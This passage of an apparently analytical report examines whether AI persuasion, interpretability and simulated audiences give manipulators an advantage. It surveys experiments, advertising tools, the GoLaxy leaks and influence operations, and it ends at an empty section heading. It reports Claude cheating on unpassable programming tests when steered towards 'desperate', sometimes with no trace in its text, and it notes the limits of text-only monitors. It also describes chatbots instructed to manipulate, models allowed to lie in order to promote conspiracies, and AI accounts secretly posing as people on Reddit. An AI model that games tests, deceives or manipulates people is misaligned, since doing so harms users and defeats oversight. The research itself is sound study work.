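Someone trying to manipulate people could use simpler methods than interpretability, so interpretability would have to work better than both prompting, which means telling a model what to do in words, and training, which means adjusting it on examples or rewards. Upworthy's headlines provide a good comparison of those two methods. Jung and An gave several systems 2,892 pairs of headlines in which one had clearly won, and counted how often each system picked the winner.

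| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 53.7% |
| Regression on word counts | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 72.1% |
| Regression on embeddings | about 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Training on clicks helped far more than switching to a much stronger model. Even a trained model with only 0.6 billion parameters beat every leading model that Jung and An prompted. These systems all worked without an explanation of why readers click. HypotheSAEs' score of 0.69 isn't directly comparable because it uses a different measure and different headline pairs. Still, a persuader who only wants to pick the winning headline has little reason to prefer 20 readable hypotheses to a trained model. The hypotheses would be more useful to someone writing headlines.

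Training did not always help so much. For news clicks, the trained model only matched a prompted one that was given the reader's history. No system that used text alone did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

The evidence on steering is more mixed. Chen and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which steering changed models' behaviour more effectively than giving them examples in the prompt. However, Anthropic found that steering a finished model can make it less capable, and a persuader who is warmer but makes worse arguments may gain nothing. In Antonello and colleagues' brain experiments, stories written from a plain instruction had higher predicted responses than the best steered ones. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, and are most useful for discovering unknown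 ones. A persuader usually already knows the concept, such as warmth, flattery or urgency, and can easily request it in a prompt.

Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity. People who use a commercial chatbot through its website don't have that access, so they would need to run an open model themselves, and anyone who can do that can usually train the model too. On this evidence, interpretability gives most misusers little they couldn't get more easily by prompting or training. The most likely exception is a company that already runs a chatbot for a very large audience. It could monitor every conversation cheaply and adjust the model's internal representation of each user without leaving anything in the prompt for the user or an auditor to find.

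### Using the same methods for protection

The dashboard was meant to protect users. Nearly half of the participants used it to find biased answers, for example by changing a trait the model had inferred and asking again. One participant got a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, then an eight-day one when he set his socioeconomic status to low. Others got longer and more detailed answers when they told the model they were men. Without the dashboard, they would have had no reason to suspect that a different user would get a different answer. But three participants pointed out that the same inferences are useful to advertisers.

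A persona vector for a trait becomes active before the model starts its reply, so a developer could use it to detect that a flattering answer is coming, or to warn users that the answer may not be candid. Anthropic also used persona vectors to find training data that would make a model more sycophantic, including examples that another language model had failed to flag. In later work, Anthropic mapped a range of characters in several open models and monitored how far each model had moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

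Such monitoring may not need the model's internals, since flattery is visible in the text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested this on models that write out their reasoning before answering. In a Llama model, probes were 15.2 percentage points better than text-based methods at detecting sycophantic reasoning. In Falcon-H1R, the text-based methods were 8.7 points better. A developer therefore has to compare the methods on each model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) applies probes to both sycophancy and deception. Text-based methods are at a greater disadvantage in detecting deception, because a good lie looks like an honest answer.

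A monitor that reads only a model's text can miss an internal state that affects its behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude programming tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when they steered it away from "desperate" and 70% when they steered it towards "desperate". In one example, it cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing.

False alarms are another difficulty for a tool that warns users about manipulation. If 1% of conversations are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the others, only about 15% of its warnings will be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

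Only whoever runs a chatbot can see its internal activity, and a company that profits from manipulation is unlikely to use that access to protect users. Jaipersaud and colleagues' method offers a partial way around this, because they ran the conversations through a separate model and probed that one. A user's own software could do the same with any chatbot. This would show how another model represents the conversation, but not what the chatbot had inferred about the user or whether anyone was steering it.

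## How persuasive are AI systems now, and does knowing the target help?

A tool built on a model of cognition is worth using only if it persuades people better than the alternatives, such as an ordinary chatbot with written instructions. Until recently, chatbots seemed about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between the two on average. In newer experiments, the leading models were clearly more persuasive than people, at least in typed conversation.

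### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

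The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI models shifted attitudes by about 14 points compared with the control group. The debaters shifted them by 6.0 points less, even though they had researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, shifted attitudes by 5.9 points less than the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

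The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but the ratio is imprecise because the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

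In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that giving away part of a pound may not reveal much about real donation decisions. Typing to strangers may also have prevented the canvassers from using skills they use in person. The result is still good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say on a rating scale.

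### Why the AI did better

The AI's main advantage was probably speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its effect fell by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

The researchers think speed matters because it lets the AI supply more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After accounting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

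This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The restriction changed the AI's speed, message length and number of claims at once, and 13 group averages can fit a line closely for many reasons. But participants' ratings also support that explanation. When the AI had to slow down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood fell by about 7. Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts did no better than those who had relied on facts.

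The experiments with 76,977 participants mentioned earlier, which Hackenburg and others published in *Science* in 2025, had already suggested that information was important. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, says the aim was to find out what makes conversational AI persuasive, and that the team tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. The average shift was about 10 points, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Three possible ways of increasing it had quite different effects:

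| Method | What it involves | Effect on persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Further training of a finished model, here aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% higher |
| Prompting | Instructions on how to argue, such as supplying many facts | Up to 27% higher |
| Personalisation | Fitting answers to a person's attitudes and demographics | Small |

The first gain would add about 5 points to a 10-point shift, and the second would add about 3. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

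Listeners' reactions give persuaders little reason to be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with changed attitudes as true ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested deliberate falsehood more directly. In their experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. People whose model promoted the theory rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those whose model argued against it.

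Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the model's effect on people's beliefs. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. These protections depend on whoever runs the model, and a manipulator with an open model could leave out the instruction. But the instruction's effect suggests that truth and persuasiveness conflict less when the facts support the persuader's position.

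### Does it help to know the listener?

A widely quoted figure for the effect of personalisation also includes the effect of using an AI. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%, which would turn an even chance into a 64% one. But Salvi and colleagues got that figure by comparing GPT-4, which had demographic facts about its opponent, with human debaters. *Successive Training Stages* can't separate the two effects either, because it personalised the messages in all four of its AI conditions and gave neutral texts only to the control group.

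In a more useful comparison, a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this result with the small effects in the *Science* study and suggest that the two teams may have meant different things by personalisation.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three personalization techniques. A letter urging someone to quit smoking could use any of them. It could mention the reader's home town to signal that it was written for her. It could tell her how much she spent on cigarettes last year, which gives her feedback on her own behaviour. Or it could answer her particular reason for not quitting, such as a fear of gaining weight. Only the last requires a different argument. A model that knows a voter's age and party may change its examples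 and tone while making much the same case.

Another approach is to adapt the speaker to the audience. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) tested whether GPT-4's political messages worked better when the model took on the audience's partisanship, and compared its messages with those of professional consultants. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises the results as showing that GPT-4 did about as well as the professionals overall, but that matching the audience's partisanship brought only limited gains on average.

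Studies also measure success in different ways. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to signals from the listener's body, separates how persuasive a chatbot seems from how much people's attitudes change. It cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated to charity. These results are also a reason to doubt that steering a model towards warmth would make it much more persuasive.

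The length of the exchange may matter too. A short advertisement has room for one or two arguments, so it helps to know which will work. A chatbot that makes 37 claims may hit on the right one without knowing anything about the listener. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim independently has a probability *p* of being one that changes a given person's mind. The chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is

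1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If better targeting raises *p*, the chance that a given claim persuades the listener, from 5% to 10%, a message with a single claim becomes twice as likely to succeed. In a conversation with 37 claims, the chance that at least one persuades rises only from 85% to 98%. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this explanation for why more claims are more persuasive, that one of them is more likely to succeed, along with two others: each claim may add a little, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between the three.

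Listeners can also reveal their objections in conversation, which may make a profile less necessary. In the *Science* study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model. But PsyPost (2026) reports on research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggesting that neither targeted data nor interactive debate may give politicians the advantage they expect.

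So far, ordinary personal data seems to make long, factual conversations only slightly more persuasive, though it may help more with short messages. Richer data might help more, since interviews and survey answers improved Park and colleagues' predictions of people's opinions much more than demographic facts did. But a persuader would need to predict which argument would change a person's answer. That is harder than predicting the answer itself, and even Peng and colleagues' detailed digital twins predicted answers poorly in new situations.

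### Attempts to manipulate and their success

A persuader could also use an AI to manipulate people instead of giving them facts. Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their minds. They ran nine experiments in the UK, the US and India, covering finance, public policy and health. They compared two chatbots, one told to manipulate and one told not to deceive, with one-sided information cards.

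In each task, participants made choices and could apparently risk or give up a bonus. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake their bonus on their strategy. In the policy task, they could sign a petition or donate their bonus to a campaign group. In the health task, they chose between two dietary supplements and could exchange their bonus for a trial. The funds, campaign groups and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

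Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the chatbots' replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had checked that model's judgements against human ones. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot without them. But people who talked to the more manipulative version were not significantly more likely to change their views or to act. The table shows the significant differences in all three fields.

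| Outcome | Finance | Policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Manipulative version beat the other chatbot, and both beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Chatbot told not to deceive did worse than the cards |
| Switched sides | Both chatbots beat the cards | Both chatbots beat the cards | Manipulative version beat the other chatbot and the cards |
| Agreed to a step such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | None | Both chatbots beat the cards | None |
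| Committed money | Both chatbots beat the cards | None | None |

The chatbot instructed to manipulate therefore clearly outperformed the other chatbot on only two of the twelve outcomes. Most of the chatbots' effect seems to have come from one-sided argument in conversation, which didn't require the extra tactics. A small benefit from manipulation could still have gone undetected.

The differences between fields are harder to interpret because each field had its own task and cards. The chatbots had the least success in health, but the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from other users. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable, which may reflect Gemini's safety training on medical subjects. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference.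 A developer who tested a model in only one country and field would therefore learn little about its effect in a different country and field.

People were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the world around them. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because a chatbot might appeal to guilt when the listener is already resisting. The resistance would then explain both the tactic and the failure.

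Counting attempts is still useful for measuring process harm, the harm in the attempt itself, and a developer can do it before releasing a model. But it can't replace testing their effects on people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's own summary, adds that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

### Outside the laboratory

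Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for AI's influence in politics and on social media and found almost none. If AI is as persuasive as experiments suggest, its influence should be visible in elections and advertising. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, often don't hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trustworthy source.

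Attention is probably the largest obstacle. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. In simple terms,

people persuaded = people targeted × share who engage × share of those who change their minds.

Most experiments measure only the last term. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% replied, and of those, 10% to 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At that response rate, 17,000 of every million people texted would reply. If one in twenty of those changed their mind, the campaign would persuade 850 people. A better model of the audience that made the chatbot 10% more persuasive would add 85 people, while doubling the response rate would add 850, assuming the extra people who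 replied were as open to persuasion as the first ones. The message-screening gains calculated earlier would also shrink if most of the audience never read the message.

AI saves campaigns only a modest amount when estimates include the cost of reaching people. Simon reports that Chen, Kalla and colleagues put the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it would not transform an election by itself.

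Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. He notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and that polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. But polls miss for many reasons, and a half-point effect could easily be hidden by a four-point error. An advertisement with AI-generated pictures is also very different from a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot, so its failure is poor evidence about whether such conversations persuade people.

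Participants in experiments also hear only one persuader arguing one side, whereas a voter hears from both parties, friends and the news. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if two sides with equally good AI cancel each other out, the companies supplying the AI could gain power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment chose again after about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. A campaign that talked to voters in spring would therefore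 have little effect left by autumn unless it talked to them again.

People who are more worried can answer several of these points. AI's persuasive effect faded, but AI kept at least as large a share of it as human persuaders did, and a persuader could time a conversation for the week before a vote. Distrust may not protect people much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

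Some evidence also comes from less artificial settings. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, chatbots argued for leading candidates during election campaigns in the US, Canada and Poland. Tadepalli himself describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements, although participants still had to agree to talk. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, researchers from Zurich secretly used GPT-4o accounts to join discussions. Linch reports that these accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, which most approved experiments would not allow, so laboratory results may sometimes understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. But people who post on ChangeMyView are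 asking for arguments against their view, so the accounts did not have to win their attention first.

Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible effects, and judges AI to be between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes deception, building relationships and mass influence. One reason, given in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models at about the normal rate for office work. If the models were already better than most professionals at such work, the adoption rate should be closer to that in programming. Linch still expects AI to exceed the best human persuaders, possibly soon.

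Reports of misuse can't settle the dispute. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists several recent cases of people using AI for influence, but notes that these cases don't show how effective the AI was. Persuaders also face different obstacles. A stranger has to win someone's attention before a chatbot can use its advantage, but a company whose chatbot people consult every day already has their attention. Such a company could also repeat its message before the effect faded. Hackenburg and colleagues propose testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, since their own experiments measured only how much of it remained after the conversations stopped.

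## Who could misuse these methods, and what have they done so far?

A model of how people think is worth more to some persuaders than to others, depending on what data they have, how they reach people and what they could do without it. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, propose a three-stage test for judging how likely people are to misuse an AI system:

1. Plausibility. Can someone use the system for a given harmful purpose at all?
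2. Performance. How well, cheaply and reliably does it serve that purpose, compared with other tools?
3. Observed use. Do people use it that way in practice, and if so, who does, and how often?

Goldstein and Sastry use a 2023 exercise to show why the second stage matters. MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, which alarmed policymakers, but the exercise hadn't tested whether the chatbot was any better than a search engine. The third stage matters because experts often guess wrong about who will misuse something. In the 1980s, American officials feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

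Goldstein and Sastry wrote the test for general-purpose systems such as chatbots, but its questions also suit a narrower tool such as TRIBE v2. The performance stage is the hardest to pass because the alternatives keep improving. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that researches and argues a full competitive debate using a small OpenAI model. Five experienced coaches rated the quality of its arguments 4.32 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.65, though they saw only three of each at a time. An AI judge gave it 17 wins in 20 simulated debates. Nobody tested whether it changed a listener's mind. The software has no model of how listeners think, but a misuser can use it for little more than the cost of running it.

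The table compares the groups most likely to want such a model. The weakest link is the step in the surrogate route that most limits each group. The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement.

| Group | Data and access | Weakest link | Likely uplift over live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Records of what each user clicks and watches | Uplift | Very small |
| Advertisers | Past results, purchased consumer data | From predicted response to action | Small, mainly saving time |
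| Political campaigns | Voter files, polls, donor lists | Predicting small differences between messages | Modest |
| State influence operations | Data gathered in bulk, fake accounts | Reaching people and changing their minds | Potentially large, since trials risk exposure |
| Fraudsters | Leaked data, direct messages | Uplift for mass fraud, prediction for a single victim | Almost none for mass fraud, possibly large for a single victim |

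### Platforms and advertisers

Platforms probably need brain models least, because they can observe the behaviour they want to influence. According to The Keyword, Meta's Andromeda system narrows down millions of possible advertisements in real time, using predictions learned from what people have clicked, watched or ignored. When TRIBE v2 came out, Meta had not announced any plans to add it to its advertising products.

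Suppose 1.0% of viewers would click on one advertisement and 1.1% on another. If a platform shows each to 100,000 people, the second will get more clicks about 99% of the time. A large platform can run this test quickly and earn money from the advertisements during it. By the estimate given earlier, even real brain scans would pick the better of two messages only 53% to 54% of the time. The two figures come from different kinds of comparison, but the gap is so wide that a platform would have little reason to prefer brain scans, let alone predictions of them, to its own tests.

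A prediction could be more useful for an advertisement that nobody has seen yet, but a company with records of past advertisements can train a predictor on those. Rijo (2026), in *Half of Kroger's Meta and DV360 spend went to low-converting ads*, reports that the marketing firm Vidmob trained a model to sort 1,934 advertisements for the American supermarket chain Kroger into those that led to many purchases or other desired actions and those that led to few. The model was right 81% of the time on advertisements it hadn't been trained on. That accuracy doesn't show that redesigning a weak advertisement to resemble a strong one would raise sales, because the strong ones may have promoted more popular products. Kroger still planned to test the model's advice in the market.

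Clicks and purchases don't reveal everything a platform might want to know. For instance, a company that wanted to shift its users' political views couldn't read those views directly from a click. But it could survey a sample of users, and no study described so far shows that a predicted brain response would reveal more than their answers.

### Tools built on TRIBE v2

Smaller advertisers and website owners have less data, and third parties have begun offering them brain predictions. Four days after Meta announced TRIBE v2 on 26 March 2026, *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model* (Yesilyurt, 2026) introduced NeuralSEO, a free tool meant to help web pages get more clicks from search results. Google's Gemini writes 10 to 20 possible page titles for a search term. The tool converts each title to speech, runs it through TRIBE v2, and ranks the titles by predicted activity in brain networks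 associated with attention. It offers this ranking as a forecast of which titles people will click.

The forecast depends on several doubtful steps. People read search results silently and in a list, whereas TRIBE v2 receives each title separately as a spoken sentence. For screenshots of search pages, the tool crops each part of the page and analyses it separately, so the model never receives the whole page as a searcher sees it. Yesilyurt calls the tool experimental and the scores "directional signals", and reports no comparison with real clicks.

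*Ad Brain Scorer* scores advertisements in a similar way. It groups the points on the brain's surface into seven sets, compares the predicted activity in each set with an overall average, and converts each result to a score between 0 and 1. The labels greatly overstate what the scores measure. "Visual Attention", for example, is predicted activity in the visual cortex, which a flickering background could raise without making anyone interested in the product. "Reward & Motivation" uses only areas on the surface of the frontal lobe, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region that helped forecast choices in real scans.

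Another tool, *TRIBE v2 — Creative Neural Scoring*, lists a cost of about six cents per advertisement. It gives a real company's advertisement 27.1 out of 100 overall, with an emotion score of 45.2 and a social score of 0.0. The company may not have requested the score or acted on it. NeuroPeer promotes neuromarketing with TRIBE v2 "without a single participant".

These tools exist, but their advertised ability to predict what an audience will do has not been documented. Scoring 1,000 versions of an advertisement at six cents each would cost $60, which is a bargain only if the scores are related to behaviour. In the one direct test described earlier, a measure computed from TRIBE v2's predictions did not track which parts of videos people replayed. The model's non-commercial licence also limits what an advertiser could lawfully do with it.

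Advertisers can also buy predictions that don't involve a brain model. Spot and Web's *L'IA misura le emozioni degli spot* (2026) describes a tool from the research company System1 that uses 18 million reactions to predict viewers' emotional responses and can process up to a hundred videos at once. People's reactions to advertisements are a more direct source of data than brain scans of people watching films, but a tool trained on them may still predict poorly. The industry often sells scores before showing that they work. Rijo's *Bannerflow now scores ads for attention before any budget is spent* (2026) reports that Bannerflow, which makes ad design software, announced attention heatmaps and clarity scores in October 2026 without publishing evidence for them.

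### Simulated audiences and political campaigns

Some companies sell access to simulated people. The best documented is Aaru, founded in 2024, which uses groups of AI agents to replace surveys and focus groups. Fortune (2026) lists McDonald's, Bayer, the consultancies EY and Accenture, and the advertising group Interpublic among Aaru's investors and clients. MediaPost's *IPG 'Simulation Studio' Measures Impact Of Advertising Before It Happens* reports that Interpublic planned to combine Aaru's agents with records from its consumer-data business, Acxiom. In a press release carried by The National Law Review, *Interpublic Partners with Aaru to Leverage AI-Powered Predictive Simulations*, Interpublic promised to simulate how audiences would respond to a campaign before its launch. Acxiom's records could perhaps help to build models of particular consumers, but that is conjecture, since Interpublic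 was advertising forecasts about audiences.

Ned Koh, one of Aaru's founders, defends simulation by pointing out that "people lie" in surveys, citing those who take weight-loss drugs and hide it even from their families. Surveys do have this weakness, but simulated agents may reproduce the same lies if they learn from what people say. Agents that learn from sales records may do better, but a client then needs sales records to check them.

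Aaru's best-known success is its forecast of a 2024 New York Democratic primary, which came within 371 votes of the result, according to Research Live's *Accenture invests in synthetic audience startup Aaru*. One close forecast could be partly luck, and it isn't evidence that Aaru can predict which message would change people's votes.

Campaigns already use these simulations. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported in April that Republican campaigns were using Aaru to simulate pools of voters, poll them and predict their responses to advertisements. Some also used MiroFish, which forecasts public opinion with simulated people. Users told Axios that Aaru represented local electorates well and was much faster and cheaper than polling. Their accounts are good evidence that campaigns use and like Aaru, but weak evidence that it is accurate.

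A political campaign has more reason than a shop to simulate its audience. A shop finds out within hours whether an advertisement has increased sales. A campaign can measure clicks and donations, but it can't see how anyone votes, and it learns the total too late to change its message. It can still survey real voters to test messages, so simulation mostly saves time and money. The speed may matter in the last days of a race, when a campaign has to answer an attack the same evening.

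In the 2026 midterms, campaigns used AI to make advertisements, text voters and simulate electorates. None of these uses requires a model of a particular voter. The simulated pools that Axios describes represent the voters of an area, so they are closer to a cheap poll than to a digital twin. These reports don't rule out that some campaigns modeled individuals, because a campaign that did so would have little reason to announce it and its advertisements wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

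Someone who wants to influence a politician may not need a model of the politician either. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by AI, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. A lobbyist could therefore use AI to fake letters from many concerned constituents, which is simpler than working out how one legislator thinks.

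### The GoLaxy documents

The case closest to modelling individual targets involves GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In April 2025, Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University (not the Goldstein who helped devise the three-stage test) received a link to 399 pages that appeared to be the company's internal documents. He studied them with his colleague Brett Benson, and Vanderbilt has since published them in the pair's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*.

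The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes a system that collects social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses generative AI to run fake personas, each tailored to a single target. The leaked files include profiles of more than 2,000 American public figures. The Record counts at least 117 Republican members of Congress among them, but The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports data on all members of the 117th Congress.

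The Online Citizen's article summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research organisation. The files on Taiwan include 170 detailed profiles of politicians and about 23 million household registration records. One planned project would sort people in the news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective figures. Another would simulate the "preferences, cognition and language styles" of target audiences and create at least 100 virtual personas that could interact with them in ten scripted scenarios. Of the documented operations, this comes closest to the surrogate route, but the personas were meant to talk to the audience, and the article mentions no plan to test messages on simulated targets first.

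The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, or wanted its clients to believe, than of what it achieved. Some of them seem to be sales pitches. The Record calls the approach "already operational" and says it may have reached the United States, but the two researchers wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that active use appeared to be confined to the Indo-Pacific. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) reports that the fake accounts researchers have found were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns, and that most systems in the industry still depend on human operators. Doublethink Lab linked only four accounts to the company with confidence. GoLaxy has denied the researchers' claims, including the claim that it provided technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

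If the files are genuine, they document GoLaxy's data collection. The company advertised tailored personas, but their effect on anyone's beliefs is conjecture. Its main difficulty was avoiding detection. Ohlberg explains that Western platforms had become good at spotting coordinated fake accounts, which forced GoLaxy to put more effort into making each one behave like a separate person. The company was also short of money and struggled to create personas on Facebook. A better model of the audience would not have solved any of these problems.

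In principle, such an operation could gain more than an advertiser could from testing messages on a surrogate, because every trial message it sends on a foreign platform risks exposing the account. But it would first need accounts that don't get taken down and people who listen to them.

Governments can also use predictions about people without trying to persuade them. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines leaked files from Geedge Networks, another Chinese company. Its researchers explored whether language models could combine location histories, browsing records and social ties to predict what people the state considers "harmful" would do next. The files also mention a shortage of the chips needed for this work, after which the team moved towards simpler methods. Police who act on a prediction don't have to design a message or change anyone's mind. The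 accuracy of the predictions is unclear, but even wrong ones can do harm, because the state may punish people who were never going to do anything.

### What AI companies have caught

AI companies' reports on banned accounts provide the best evidence of use so far. OpenAI published at least three on influence operations between June and October 2026. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably from China. One produced comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Another OpenAI report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), describes a fake expert institute in Israel with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

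The October report, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a more successful Russian operation and an Iranian one. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under false names, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

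AI seems to have contributed fairly little to the Russian operation's content. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material with it, though they did use it to forge leaked documents. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. The operation gained credibility by deceiving people about who was speaking, which doesn't require a model of how those people think.

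These reports give an incomplete picture. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. A company can also monitor only the models it runs. OpenAI has described a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff that ran other companies' models on its own computers for work that included profiling targets. Someone who downloads TRIBE v2 or an open language model leaves no record with its developer. The lack of a confirmed case of persuasion by digital twin is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

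### Fraudsters

Anthropic's report includes fraud among the documented uses of AI, but fraudsters don't necessarily use models of cognition. Someone who sends the same false message to a million people has little need for one. The sender can test wording on the real audience without needing anyone's consent, and learn from the replies what works. A failed message costs almost nothing, and the fraud can be profitable even if nearly everyone ignores it.

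A fraudster who targets one wealthy person, or an employee who can authorise large payments, may get only one attempt, because a clumsy first message may put the target on guard. A model of the target would then be a real help if it could predict which story they would believe. The fraudster might be able to build one from leaked records and public posts, but there is little evidence so far that such material is enough.

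Fraudsters can also do something easier, which is to pretend to be someone the victim already trusts, much as the Russian operators pretended to be a research centre. They need to know who the victim's boss or bank is, which they can get from leaked data without any model of the victim's mind. If someone did use such a model, the victim could show investigators the messages but probably couldn't tell them how the fraudster had chosen the wording.

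## What do laws, company policies and publication rules cover?

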